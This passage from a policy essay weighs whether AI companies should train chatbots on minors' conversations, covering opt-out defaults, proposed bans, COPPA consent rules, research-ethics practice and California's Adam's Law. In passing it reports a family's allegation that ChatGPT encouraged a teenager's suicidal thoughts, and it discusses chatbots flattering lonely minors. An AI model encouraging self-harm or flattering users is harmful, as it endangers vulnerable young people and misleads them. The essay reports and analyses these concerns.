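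A defender could fairly reply that an opt-in default doesn't reveal people's wishes either, since some teenagers would happily contribute their chats but will never find the setting. Any default will therefore go against some people's wishes, and the choice should depend on which mistake is worse. A company that leaves out a teenager who would have agreed can ask her again next month, but it cannot easily undo training on the chats of one who would have refused. Microsoft's opt-out, for instance, covers only future conversations, so a user who finds the setting after a year cannot use it to withdraw earlier chats.

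### Minors on adult accounts

An opt-out rule works only if someone knows there is something to opt out of. Many parents seem to know little about their children's chatbot use, and a parent who doesn't know her son has an account will not look for its training setting.

Anthropic bars users under 18 but, at the time of the Stanford study, did not verify users' ages before they created an account. If a 15-year-old claims to be an adult, Anthropic trains on his chats by default and keeps them for up to five years, compared with 30 days if he opts out. Microsoft's exclusion of minors fails in the same way if he signs in with a false date of birth. However, its terms for the older Copilot app also rule out training on the chats of anyone who isn't signed in, which protects some minors whose ages Microsoft doesn't know.

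Age prediction can identify some of these users, though it mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. OpenAI might still train on a teenager's chats after identifying her, because linked teenage accounts have the same default training setting as adult accounts.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) proposes a different way to identify minors. Parents would mark a phone or computer as a child's when they set it up, and the device would pass that signal to apps and websites. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, wants apps to use the signal to block age-restricted content. Companies could also use it to exclude minors' chats from training without asking anyone for an identity document. The signal would not identify minors who borrow an adult's device or whose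 parents never set it.

### Who gets the benefit

The company gets a better product to sell to everyone, while minors benefit only if the company uses their chats to fix problems that minors have. Even then, because training a new model takes time, a 17-year-old's conversations may mainly help those who are 14 when the model comes out. She might be glad to help them, but an opt-out rule lets the company use her chats without asking her.

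Minors who use Claude by claiming to be adults are even less likely to benefit. Anthropic doesn't allow them to use it, so it has less reason to use their conversations to improve Claude for people their age.

A company that relied on the representation argument could better support it by publishing how often its model misreads teenagers' messages, before and after training on their chats, and by promising to use the chats only to reduce those errors. CalChamber defended access to minors' data by pointing to tools that would support minors, but the bill it opposed covered the training of any AI system. The need for better tools for minors justifies using their data to build those tools, but an opt-out rule also lets a company use the data for a coding assistant or a shopping guide.

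## The view that minors' conversations should never be used

The strictest answer would keep the homework chat out of training even if the girl and her parents agreed to let the company use it. Many organisations sound as if they hold this view, but most would allow exceptions. A ban on all training would stop a company from using minors' chats even to build a self-harm detector. A ban on commercial or general-purpose training would stop it from using them to improve the chatbot it sells, but would still allow the detector.

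### Who wants a ban, and how wide

In August 2026, Fairplay, Common Sense Media, the Center for Digital Democracy and other groups, including EPIC (2026), sent a letter urging US senators to pass a ban. They argued that no child should have to give up private conversations and feelings so that a company can improve its products, but they accepted an exception for finding and fixing safety risks.

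The bill they supported was the U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), sponsored by Senator Ed Markey. The text he prepared that month bars a company that knows a user is under 18 from training on her personal data or passing it to anyone else for training. The company may still use the data to test for risks of harm to users and to address the risks it finds. The ban applies even if the user or a parent consents to training, though a parent can let the chatbot draw on a child's earlier messages for up to 30 days instead of the default three.

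A company probably could not avoid the bill's restrictions by removing the girl's name from the homework chat, because a separate clause covers everything a known minor types or uploads, whether or not it identifies her. The company may use that material only to answer her and to deal with risks of harm, so it could not keep the chat to test whether its next model explains ratios better. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill on 5 August but removed the right of private individuals to sue, which EPIC regrets in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

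Fairplay's *Childhood Made by Humans* goes further on schools, asking them to stop using generative AI for five years while school leaders test whether it is safe and helps pupils learn. That would prevent many conversations, but it is a position on using AI, and a school could adopt it without any view on training.

International bodies are more cautious about a ban. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child monitors the UN's children's rights convention, and its *General comment No. 25* (2021) explains how the convention applies online. The committee asks governments to outlaw profiling children for commercial purposes, but it does not ask them to outlaw training. It accepts informed consent from the child or a parent, depending on the child's age and capacity. In the ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), the committee, UNICEF and other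 bodies object to companies training on children's data "without consent", which implies that consent could make it acceptable.

UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children*, updated in 2025, sets ten requirements for child-centred AI. One is to protect children's data and privacy, but none bans training on that data. The 2021 edition asked developers to include a diversity of children's data in their datasets, according to a summary by UNICEF Switzerland and Liechtenstein. In a joint statement, the British children's rights group 5Rights Foundation (2026) lists training on children's data under "privacy violations" and criticises companies for treating the data as a commercial asset. Either a ban or a strict consent rule could address that complaint.

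### A child cannot understand the use or undo it

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody should decide to use a child's chats for training, because the child can't judge that decision at 12 or reverse it at 18. Adults, by contrast, can find out what they are agreeing to and can often change their minds later. Addae and colleagues note that children may not understand the risks of revealing private information, and that friendly chatbots can encourage them to overshare. They also point out that the European right to erasure is hard to apply to a trained model.

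The last step assumes that her parents can't decide for her, but parents often make irreversible decisions for their children, such as agreeing to surgery. Supporters can reply that parents normally do this to benefit the child, while training on her chat mostly benefits other people. Many parents also have little experience of AI. UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) reports that children in its survey were over three times more likely to use AI than their parents or caregivers.

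The argument that minors don't understand training is much weaker for a 17-year-old than for a 6-year-old. The UN committee wants governments to respect children's "evolving capacities", meaning their growing ability to exercise their rights themselves. A ban that covers everyone under 18 makes no allowance for this. The ban takes little from a 17-year-old, who can still use the chatbot and could donate her old chats when she turns 18, but it overrides her choice. If the worry is that users don't understand training, a ban for children combined with consent for teenagers would fit that worry better.

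Suppose, though, that no prompt can make the model repeat the girl's words from the homework chat, and no test on the model can show that the company trained on them. The training still can't be undone, but an irreversible act isn't necessarily harmful. Irreversibility makes a harm worse, and it is hard to identify a harm here. She may still have been wronged, as she would be if a stranger read her diary and forgot it, but valid permission would remove that complaint.

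The argument regains some strength because nobody knows in advance which chats will leave a trace in the model. If each chat had a one in ten million chance of reaching a stranger (an invented figure), a company that trained on a billion minors' chats should expect about 100 leaks. The risk to any one child would be tiny, but the company could be almost certain that its policy would expose somebody. Methods for extracting training data may also improve after the company has released the model.

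How permanent the exposure is depends on whether the public can download the model. A company can retire or destroy a model that it runs only on its own servers. *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (Khan, 2025) lists the destruction of models among the remedies the FTC has obtained in children's cases, though no company is likely to retire or destroy a model for one family. A company can't recall copies that the public has downloaded. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to keep identifiable chats out of training, especially for downloadable models, but not to ban training that demonstrably leaves no trace of any one child.

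### The right to an open future

In a 1980 essay, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a "right to an open future". A child can't yet choose a career or a religion for herself, so adults must keep those choices open until she can. Feinberg was writing about upbringing, including Amish parents who wanted to end their children's schooling early. His principle, applied to data, suggests that a company should not use a 12-year-old's words in ways that narrow her options at 25. The UN committee similarly warns that data processing can continue to affect children later in life.

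Suppose the girl tells a chatbot at 12 that she has hurt herself, and at 22 she applies for a job. A model might repeat what she wrote to someone who knows her name. Or the employer might use a screening tool built on a model that has learned to associate her way of writing with poor mental health. The tool could rate her lower even if the model was never trained on her chats, because it could have learned the association from other people's. Leaving out every minor's chats would help here only if the model couldn't learn the association from adults' chats or public posts.

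A ban on profiling deals with the screening tool more directly. The UN committee's proposed ban on commercial profiling extends to inferences from group data. The U.S. Senate bill would bar chatbot companies from profiling known minors, but it would not protect her from an employer when she is 22. The stored log may be a bigger threat than the model, since it contains her exact words and perhaps her account details. A company could avoid that threat by deleting the log on time.

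Feinberg's principle applies to other children's futures too. If a model mistakes a 15-year-old's suicidal message for a joke, he may die. If using minors' chats turned out to prevent such mistakes, the principle would give a reason to use them as well as a reason not to. A supporter of a ban can answer that protecting one child doesn't entitle a company to use another child's secrets. That answer is serious when the secrets could get out, but much less so when the company has removed any realistic chance of exposure.

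### Words said in confidence

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a way to explain what could be wrong with training even if nothing leaks. On her theory of privacy as "contextual integrity", information should move according to the norms of the setting where people share it. To judge a flow, she asks who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind it is and on what terms it moves. For example, a patient can tell her doctor about a pregnancy without agreeing that the doctor may tell her employer.

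The girl mentioned her parents' quarrel to explain why her homework was late. Training could send that information to a reviewer, then to a dataset, and then into a product that the company sells to other people. She would still be the sender, but the recipients and terms would be different. The information also concerns her father, and nobody asked him. The UN committee has a related rule that organisations should use children's data only for the purpose they gathered it for. If another use could legitimately benefit the child, the committee asks for openness and consent.

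Few children who tell a chatbot about a quarrel would expect that a stranger might read about it. A defender of training could reply that chatbots are too new to have settled norms, and that users of a commercial product should expect the company to learn from them. A better reply is that people who help children also learn from them. A school counsellor who discusses a difficult case with her supervisor passes on something a pupil told her, and most people accept this because it helps the counsellor do her job. Nissenbaum's theory can allow this, since she judges a new flow of information partly by whether it serves the purposes of the setting.

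Under contextual integrity, training a chatbot to respond better to frightened children is easier to defend than training a shopping assistant on the same chats. But most chatbot companies lack a counsellor's professional duties of confidentiality. Contextual integrity therefore gives a strong reason to ban general-purpose training, and a weaker reason to ban training that improves the kind of help the child was seeking.

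It also explains why so few groups want a total ban. In the joint statement, the UN bodies want platforms to detect grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them, and they suggest that companies use classifiers to catch harmful content. Developers could write artificial examples or pay adults to play the parts, but a total ban would exclude real conversations, which may contain warning signs that nobody would think to invent.

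Markey's exception allows the training, but his profiling ban has no exception for safety. The bill defines profiling as processing data to detect and classify a user's personality and behavioural characteristics. That definition could cover a classifier that marks a teenager as suicidal. If so, a company could build the classifier but not run it on the teenagers it was meant for. A classifier that flags a dangerous message without labelling the person would be less likely to fall under the ban.

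### Whether children would stop confiding

UNICEF estimates that more than 2 million children across ten countries have asked AI for advice about their worries. Some may feel unable to ask anyone else. If they learned that a company might train AI on what they say, they might leave out the important part or stop asking. The UN committee found that adolescents especially wanted confidential health services online, and it warns that monitoring children for safety can keep them from contacting a helpline.

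This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Most respondents in the Common Sense Media survey thought chatbots might train on what people tell them, yet more than a third of the AI users had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI. They may not have thought about training at the time, or they may worry more about a parent reading the chat than about a company using it. A good test would be to tell some minors that their chats will be used for training and others that they won't, then compare what each group discloses.

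A ban might also reassure children less than its supporters hope. Companies would still check chats for abuse and danger, so a child who fears that someone will read her messages would still have reason to.

A ban on using minors' conversations is in some tension with the advocates' other aims. In their letter to the Senate, EPIC and its allies worry that children already confide too much in chatbots, and report that a quarter of the children who discuss their feelings with AI say it sometimes understands them better than most people do. If a ban made children feel safer, some would confide more. Advocates can consistently want a child in trouble to be able to ask a chatbot for help and not want it to become her closest friend, but then they need other rules to prevent the friendship.

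### The incentive to draw out more talk

Khan warned that AI gives businesses another reason to collect and keep children's data. A company that trains on minors' conversations gains from longer and more revealing ones, so it has a reason to design a chatbot that keeps minors talking. In *Youth AI Privacy Act*, a one-page summary of his bill, Markey says he wants to change the financial incentives that lead companies to train chatbots to promote "extreme emotional attachment".

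Training is probably a small part of companies' incentive to keep children talking. Companies also want users to come back because they sell subscriptions and advertising. Markey's bill would also ban advertising to known minors, rewards for frequent use and most push alerts. Those rules would do more than a training ban alone to stop companies from prolonging children's conversations.

A ban should have more effect on sycophancy, because it would stop companies from training their chatbots to give the answers that lonely 14-year-olds like best. It would not remove flattery that the chatbots have learned from adults.

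The incentive is also stronger for products made for children. Fairplay (2026) criticises Amira, a reading tutor for schools, for collecting pupils' voices to train its models. Amira needs children's recordings even more than Alexa did, since its whole business is listening to children read. Without them, the tutor might misjudge pupils' reading more often, perhaps especially for children with unusual accents or speech difficulties. The company could instead pay families for recordings made for training. A ban on training on pupils' ordinary lessons would allow this, but a ban on all training with children's data would not.

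### How a company would know whom to exclude

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, opposes Markey's bill even though it favours limits on training. It argues that if companies owe minors special protection, they will check everyone's age and have to collect more personal data to do so. It also calls the bill's safety exception vague, because the exception lets companies use minors' data to address "harm to users" without clearly defining the phrase.

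The bill doesn't require age checks. In Straight Arrow News' *The privacy paradox*, the digital rights group Public Knowledge defends leaving them out, noting that federal courts have struck down similar child-safety laws over mandatory age gates. But the bill's ban applies when a company knows a user is a minor or when the circumstances fairly imply it. A girl who uploads a school worksheet and mentions her teacher has given a reasonably strong hint that she is a minor. To avoid penalties, a company could check ages or stop training on any chat that might come from a minor.

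EFF would rather limit training on everyone's chats, which would also protect a 12-year-old who had claimed to be 30. But companies would lose far more data than under a ban covering only minors' chats, including chats that adults would gladly have shared.

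## The view that parents and teenagers should decide

Under a consent rule, a company leaves a minor's homework chat out of training until someone with the right to decide agrees. A parent would decide for a 12-year-old, and an older teenager might decide for herself.

One argument for asking families' permission is that they know things companies don't. One mother may know that her son only asks about spelling, while another may be in a custody dispute in which a record of her daughter's complaints could matter. Asking lets each mother use what she knows to decide. It also makes a company explain its plan to people who can refuse, which gives it a reason to propose something modest, such as using the chats only to improve its answers to children and deleting them after six months.

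Consent is much less meaningful if the person giving it doesn't understand the request, can't easily refuse, or can't consent for the people the chat is about. COPPA has required parental consent since 2000, so there is plenty of experience with such a rule.

### What COPPA now requires

The Federal Trade Commission revised its COPPA rule in 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Before a covered company collects a child's information, it must notify a parent of what it wants to collect and how it intends to use it, and get the parent's consent. It must get consent again before any material change. A company that collected chats only to answer questions, and later decided to train on them, would almost certainly need new consent.

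To check that the person answering is the parent, the company can have them sign a form, use a payment card, call a staffed phone line, or submit an identity document that software and a trained employee compare with a picture of their face. The revision added a cheaper method, in which the parent agrees by text message and the company confirms with a second text, a letter or a call. A child could fairly easily give her own number and answer the text. The FTC therefore allows this method, like an older one using email, only for companies that don't disclose children's information to others.

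Stronger checks put parents off. PRIVO, which runs one of the compliance programmes the FTC has approved, told the commission that at most 11% of parents use a credit card to give consent when a company offers that method, even if they know the charge will be refunded. The revised rule no longer requires a charge, which the FTC expects to help. The 11% figure doesn't show how many of the other parents objected to the data collection and how many just didn't want to use a card.

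**Separate consent for disclosure** is the change that matters most for AI. Parents could already agree to a company's own use of their child's information while refusing to let it disclose the information to third parties. Now the company must get separate consent for the disclosure, unless the disclosure is integral to the service, meaning the company needs it to provide what the customer asked for. The company can ask during sign-up or later, but the parent must agree to the disclosure through a distinct action, and consent obtained through a form designed to trick the parent doesn't count.

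In its commentary, the FTC adds that disclosing a child's information "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral. Common Sense Media and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, another advocacy group, had asked for this. The passage covers only disclosure to third parties, so it doesn't require separate consent when a company trains its own model on chats from its own service.

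The FTC's view of first-party training has to be inferred from its discussion of data retention. The draft rule barred companies from keeping children's data for a "secondary purpose", and the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, asked whether that included improving products. The FTC replied that a company may collect data for several purposes, including improving its service. The company must publish each purpose, along with the business need for keeping the data for that purpose and a time limit for deleting it. The commission then removed the confusing phrase from the final rule.

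Improving a product can be a legitimate reason to keep children's data if the parent has consented and the company sets a time limit. The Alexa case had left this question open. The FTC refused to allow indefinite storage for any purpose, although companies asked for exceptions for fraud prevention, saved games and lifetime subscriptions. But it set no maximum period, so a company can choose its own and defend it as reasonably necessary.

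A recording of a child's voice already counted as personal information, and the revision adds voiceprints, which are templates that can pick out one child's voice. The FTC had proposed covering all data derived from a child's voice but dropped the idea because some of that data can't identify anyone. General statistics on how six-year-olds pronounce "r", for example, probably aren't covered.

A voice assistant can still respond to a child without asking her parent first if the company collects only the audio, uses it only to answer her request, doesn't disclose it to anyone and deletes it immediately afterwards. Keeping the recording for training breaks those conditions, so the company would need the parent's consent. The FTC declined to extend this exception to photographs of children's faces.

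### Two apps

Suppose a 10-year-old boy practises fractions in a homework app. The company behind it has no model of its own, so it sends his messages to an outside developer whose model writes the replies. That disclosure is integral to the service, because the app can't answer him without it. The company must mention the disclosure in its notice to his parents but doesn't need their separate consent for it.

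If the developer also wants to train future models on his chats, the homework company must tell his mother what kind of business will receive them and why, and get her separate consent. It can't use the text-message method to get it. If she refuses, the company must still let him use the app, because the FTC has maintained since 1999 that a company may not make a child's participation depend on consent to third-party disclosure. The company therefore needs a way for the developer to answer the boy's messages without training on them.

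The law is less clear if the developer uses the chats only to fine-tune a model for this one app. A contractor that uses the data only to support a service's internal operations isn't a third party under the rule. But the rule's list of internal operations covers maintaining the service and analysing how it functions, and doesn't mention developing new models, so a cautious company would ask for the separate consent.

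A developer that trains its own model on what children type into its own children's app still needs verifiable parental consent, because COPPA covers the use of a child's information as well as its disclosure. The developer's notice must explain the intended use, and its published retention policy must list training as a purpose and set a time limit.

But the developer can ask the boy's mother to agree, in one request, to collecting his messages, answering them and training on them, and nothing in the rule clearly stops it from turning him away if she refuses. COPPA forbids a company from making a child disclose more than an activity reasonably requires, even with consent, but that doesn't help much here because the app needs his messages to answer them. If his mother agrees and later tells the company to stop using his information, the Federal Trade Commission generally lets the company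 end his service.

It is also unclear how plainly the developer has to mention training. Children's groups wanted notices to state a purpose for each type of data, but the FTC decided this could make them too complicated. A promise to "improve our services" might cover training a better fractions tutor, but it would be a stretch to rely on it for a general model that the developer sells to banks.

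The two companies' duties differ because the separate-consent requirement was always about sharing data, not because one kind of training is safer for the boy. A model trained in-house may reach far more people than one trained by an outside developer. The distinction also favours large companies. The FTC estimates that about 6,140 operators fall under the rule and at least 94% of them are small. Few of those can train a large model themselves. A small company whose supplier wants the chats must therefore ask parents twice, while a large company that owns both the app and the model asks once. Parents have as much reason to want a separate choice about in-house training as about outside training, and a better rule would give them one for both.

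Either company might instead try removing names and account numbers before training, since COPPA covers only identifiable information. That might work for a chat about fractions, but it is much riskier for one that mentions Linden Street School and a father asleep in his car, because those details could still identify the child.

### Children the rule misses

Besides leaving out teenagers, COPPA misses many children under 13. A service aimed at children has to assume that its users are children, though it may ask visitors their age if its audience is mainly older. A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot has duties only if it actually knows that it is collecting a child's information, and the FTC maintains that such companies have no duty to investigate. A 10-year-old who has entered a false birth date may well tell the chatbot that she is in fifth grade. Courts haven't settled whether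 a company "knows" something that its software has processed but no employee has read.

The rule can even discourage a company from finding out which of its users are children. Google asked the FTC to let companies estimate age from a selfie without first getting parental consent, as they already can with a typed birth date. The FTC made no such exception, because a photograph of a child is personal information. A company may therefore need a parent's consent before it can use a selfie to check whether a user is a child.

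The other gap is schools. Under existing FTC guidance, a school can consent on parents' behalf if the company uses pupils' data for education and not for other commercial purposes. In 2024 the FTC proposed writing a version of this into the rule, but it held back because the change might have conflicted with the Department of Education's planned changes to its own student privacy rules. It is therefore uncertain whether a school can approve training, and parents may never see the request. Using pupils' recordings to improve the reading tutor they use in class might count as educational, but using them to improve a product the company sells elsewhere should not.

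### Bills to cover teenagers

The Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act, known as COPPA 2.0, would close the gap for teenagers by extending COPPA's protections to everyone under 17. Under the Senate's version, teenagers would give consent for themselves. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 5 March 2026 at Senator Markey's request, according to the Congressional Record. Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) reported in June that the bill had stalled.

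The House of Representatives has its own version, which Future of Privacy Forum's *What's New in COPPA 2.0?* dates to November 2025. House leaders later put a revised text into a larger package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act. The draft they announced on 22 June, described in Future of Privacy Forum's *June 2026 Redline Comparison* (2026), counts anyone under 14 as a child and those aged 14 to 17 as teenagers. It would also apply when a company "knows or should have known" a user's age. That would affect chatbots more than any other change in the draft, because a company could no longer ignore signs of a user's age, such as repeated mentions of a fifth-grade teacher.

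The House passed the package on 29 June, as Speaker of the House Mike Johnson's *House Passes KIDS Act to Protect Children, Teens Online* (2026) announced. The vote was 267–117, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*. That fight is mostly about a "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to guard against harm to minors, rather than about consent. Senators regard the duty as essential, but the package leaves it out. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the main obstacle is a competing Senate measure. On 5 August a Senate committee unanimously approved that chamber's Kids Online Safety Act, and Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, reported that the two chambers still had to settle their differences. Unless they do so before this Congress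 ends in early January 2027, the bills will have to start again.

Not all large companies oppose the change. Google endorsed COPPA 2.0 shortly before a Senate committee approved it, according to IAPP's *Markey outlines where US Senate stands with children’s online safety*, and one of Google's policy directors said she would like many of the key protections to cover everyone under 18. Google was already asking teenagers to opt in to training, so a consent rule would burden it less than OpenAI.

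State lawmakers are relying less on consent. Mayer Brown's *Children’s Privacy Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a move from COPPA's model of parental permission towards direct restrictions on what companies may do, for example in targeted advertising. Courts have blocked all or part of several state child-safety laws, so this approach isn't necessarily quicker.

### Whether people read and understand the request

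In an experiment described in *The biggest lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2020), 543 university students signed up for a social network the researchers had invented. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy. The rest spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken about half an hour to read. The terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed both this clause and an alarming one about data sharing.

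The students in the experiment were deciding for themselves, and parents may take more care over a child's data than students take over their own. A COPPA notice is also supposed to be much shorter than a full privacy policy. Still, the experiment recorded what people did when they thought the sign-up was real, which is better evidence than asking them whether they read privacy policies.

Shorter notices may not solve the problem. In *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) randomly gave people different versions of a privacy notice before asking them about their sex lives. Simplified notices and warning labels made little or no difference to what people understood or how much they revealed. A request for permission to train on a minor's chats is harder to simplify than most, because a parent has to understand that a company can delete a chat and still keep what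 a model learned from it.

Parents sometimes help their children get round the age limits that consent rules produce. *Why parents help their children lie to Facebook about age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) reports a survey of 1,007 American parents of children aged 10 to 14. Facebook barred children under 13, which meant it did not have to collect parental consent. Yet 55% of the parents of 12-year-olds said their child had an account, and about three quarters of those parents had helped to create it. The survey is old and relies on parents' own reports, but parents still have the same incentive. If a chatbot bans children under 13, a parent who wants her son to have help with fractions can type in a false birth date, and the company will then not ask her whether it may train on his conversations.

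*Digital by Default* (Stoilova, Livingstone and Nandagiri, 2020) describes focus groups with 169 British children aged 11 to 16. The children thought of privacy mainly as a matter between people, such as which friends could see a photo. They tended to picture personal information as something they chose to hand over, and understood less about what companies collect in other ways or infer from the data they have. Focus groups can't show how common a belief is, but this one fits Common Sense Media's findings on how unsure minors are about training. A 15-year-old may be careful about what her classmates can read and never consider that a company could train on her chats.

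This evidence counts against consent as companies usually seek it, with a long document and a button. None of these studies tested a short conversation about one specific use, with a question at the end to check that the parent or teenager had understood. That might work better, though it would cost more and produce fewer agreements. The studies weaken the case for the opt-out rule at least as much, because a parent who won't read a notice that needs her answer is even less likely to look for a setting.

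### When parent and child disagree

COPPA gives the decision to the parent alone. If a 12-year-old's mother agrees to training and the girl objects, the company may still use her chats. Congress wrote COPPA with small children's names and addresses in mind, and a parent can judge better than an 8-year-old whether to share those. A chat log is different because it often contains things the child would not tell her parent.

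A parent's right to review the data a company holds about a child is a useful safeguard for a home address, but with chatbot conversations it lets a father ask to see what his daughter wrote about him. A consent request that included examples of her chats, so that he could make an informed choice, would show him the same thing even if he hadn't asked.

COPPA treats information about a child's parents, such as the quarrel in the homework chat, as the child's personal information when the company stores it with something that identifies her. Her mother can therefore approve its use. Her father has just as much at stake, but the company needs only one parent's consent. The teacher she mentioned has no say. Most conversations about personal problems involve other people, and no practical consent rule could require a company to ask all of them. A company could at least try to remove details about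 third parties before training, or leave out chats that are mainly about someone else.

A parental consent rule works worst when a child tells a chatbot that a parent is hurting her. The company may have to ask the parent she has accused for consent. That parent has a strong reason to refuse, and she may be in danger if he reads the chat. COPPA lets a company collect a child's name and contact details without consent to protect her safety, but that exception doesn't extend to training on her conversations. A parental consent rule will therefore tend to exclude some of the chats that could best teach a model to recognise abuse.

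Letting teenagers decide for themselves avoids some of this, but a 13-year-old may agree to something her parents would have stopped. A workable compromise is to require the teenager's consent and let her parents veto it until she is about 16. Her parents could block training on all her chats without learning what is in them.

### Changing one's mind

When a parent withdraws consent and asks for deletion, COPPA requires the company to remove the child's information so that it is no longer kept in retrievable form. This requirement is clear enough for a chat log, but the FTC didn't explain how it applies to a model already trained on that log.

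Because training is hard to reverse, the request for consent should warn parents that they may not be able to withdraw it fully. Companies could also make the decision less final by waiting 90 days before training on a child's chats. If a parent changed their mind during that time, the company would only have to delete the chats. The child could also use that time to exclude individual conversations. Waiting would be a small burden on the company, since it trains new models at intervals anyway.

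### How researchers ask

Scientists who study children have dealt with many of these problems for decades. Under US federal rules, which apply mainly to research the government funds or oversees, a parent gives permission and a child old enough to understand gives her assent. Assent means she actively agrees, so researchers can't treat her silence as a yes. Many review boards expect researchers to seek assent from children starting at about age seven.

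A child's refusal normally stands, even if her parents have agreed. A board can override it if the study offers her an important health benefit that she couldn't get elsewhere. Training a chatbot on her conversations offers her nothing comparable, so by this standard a 10-year-old who said no would stay out of the dataset.

In research with children, an independent board examines a study's risks before researchers approach anyone, and it can stop the study or demand changes. Families therefore don't have to understand everything, because somebody competent has already checked the studies they choose among. COPPA has no such step, so a parent who reads an AI company's notice has to judge for herself how risky training is. When a child in a long-running study reaches adulthood, researchers generally need the child's own consent to continue. A chatbot company could likewise ask users again at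 18 before training further on anything they wrote as minors.

A company that paid families for their chats could explain the training to parent and child together and ask both for permission. Children from troubled homes would still be underrepresented. That would matter a lot when teaching a model how frightened children ask for help, though little when teaching it how 10-year-olds ask about fractions.

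The research rules also allow for cases where asking parents would not protect the children, as in a study of abused or neglected children. A review board can then waive parental permission if another safeguard replaces it. COPPA has no equivalent waiver for chatbot companies, and few people would want a company to grant itself one.

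## The view that only safety work should be allowed

A safety-only rule would allow a company to train on minors' conversations to protect minors, but not for any other purpose. Consent rules instead allow training based on who agrees to it.

A safety-only rule is appealing because minors both supply the data and benefit from its use. If a 14-year-old's message about hurting herself helps a classifier recognise the next such message, she has helped someone in her own position. That is a better reason to use her message than improving a coding assistant, but nobody has asked her permission. A safety team would also want the part of the homework chat about the shouting and the father asleep in the car, and would have little use for the part about ratios. A safety-only rule would therefore allow much less training than an opt-out rule, but that training would draw on the most private conversations.

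### Three years of bills in California

California lawmakers have come closest to this view, although their bill relied on consent. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's 2024 bill, AB 2877, began as a flat ban on training AI with minors' sensitive personal information, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. She amended it to allow for "beneficial AI", but the new text did not require the AI to be beneficial, so a developer could have trained any system with a family's consent.

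The condition that developers first aggregate the data would have been awkward for safety work. Aggregated data usually describes groups, such as the share of 14-year-olds who mention self-harm, but a classifier has to learn from individual messages. If "aggregate" meant only pooling one child's data with other people's, the condition would have added very little. The bill did not become law, so no one had to decide which meaning applied.

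Bauer-Kahan's next attempt, AB 1064 in 2025, was mainly about dangerous products. Its training rules applied only to "covered products", such as companion chatbots that could foreseeably manipulate a child into harmful behaviour. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1064* (2025) describes two overlapping rules in the May version. One required consent before a developer trained a covered product on the data of anyone under 16, and the other banned knowing or reckless training on minors' data altogether. In July Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the consent rule, leaving only the ban. Amendments on 5 September removed the ban too, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1064* (2025).

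The ban, while it lasted, might have blocked some of the safety work that children's groups want to keep. The products it covered included systems that assess a child's emotional state outside medical settings and emergencies, and a self-harm classifier is arguably one of them.

In a letter, CCIA (2025) and allied trade groups raised a related problem. They argued that a chatbot learning to defend itself against cyberattacks would train on network activity that almost certainly includes minors' activity. They also gave the example of a parent who asks for a birthday poem for a 10-year-old and types in the child's date of birth. The poem example shows that adults supply a good deal of information about children, which a company would fail to exclude if it left out only minors' accounts. The cyberattack example shows that any safety-only rule has to settle whether protecting a computer system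 counts as safety.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared it could lead to a total ban on minors using companion chatbots. By then the bill no longer limited training, so his veto isn't evidence of his view on such limits.

Early in 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*. It would have required companies to let parents control whether a child's personal data was used for training. It set no default for that control, so OpenAI could have kept training on teenagers' chats unless someone opted out. A coalition of child safety advocates and other groups criticised both the measure and the way its sponsors had proposed it, and OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted it.

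The Legislature then passed SB 1119, by Senator Steve Padilla, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Padilla's office says the law's short name, Adam's Law, honours Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025. His family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over several months.

Earlier drafts of SB 1119 barred companies from using a minor's personal information for any purpose the bill did not expressly authorise. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) pointed out that the bill expressly authorised no purposes at all. Read literally, the bill would have stopped a chatbot from using a minor's question to produce an answer. The final version listed permitted purposes, but this change may have been more a response to that complaint than a decision about training.

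### What Adam's Law permits

The list is in section 21813 of Adam's Law, which applies from 1 July 2027 to companies that let minors in California use their companion chatbots. They may use or share personal information gathered through the chatbot only as far as is necessary to do one of the following:

- provide or maintain a product or service that the minor requested
- protect "user safety, security, or service integrity"
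- comply with the law or defend legal claims

The section doesn't mention training, but training on a chat is clearly a way of using it. The section also doesn't let parents agree to wider uses, so in this respect it is stricter than a consent rule. A mother who wants to donate her son's chats to improve the chatbot can't do so through the service.

A self-harm classifier has the strongest case for being allowed under this section. It protects users, and the law separately requires a crisis protocol for minors, which is hard to run without some way of detecting who is in danger. But real messages would not be "necessary" for training the classifier if invented ones worked just as well. There is a similar case for age prediction, because the law requires companies to deal with users' ages.

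**Fine-tuning for age-appropriate answers** is a mixed case. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from flattering minors excessively, claiming to be conscious, or encouraging minors to rely on them for emotional support. A company that used minors' chats to train its chatbot out of these behaviors could argue that it was complying with the law. That argument would not cover teaching the chatbot to explain ratios in words that suit a 12-year-old, so the company would have to argue that better explanations are necessary to provide the service the child asked for, even though the chatbot had already explained the ratio.

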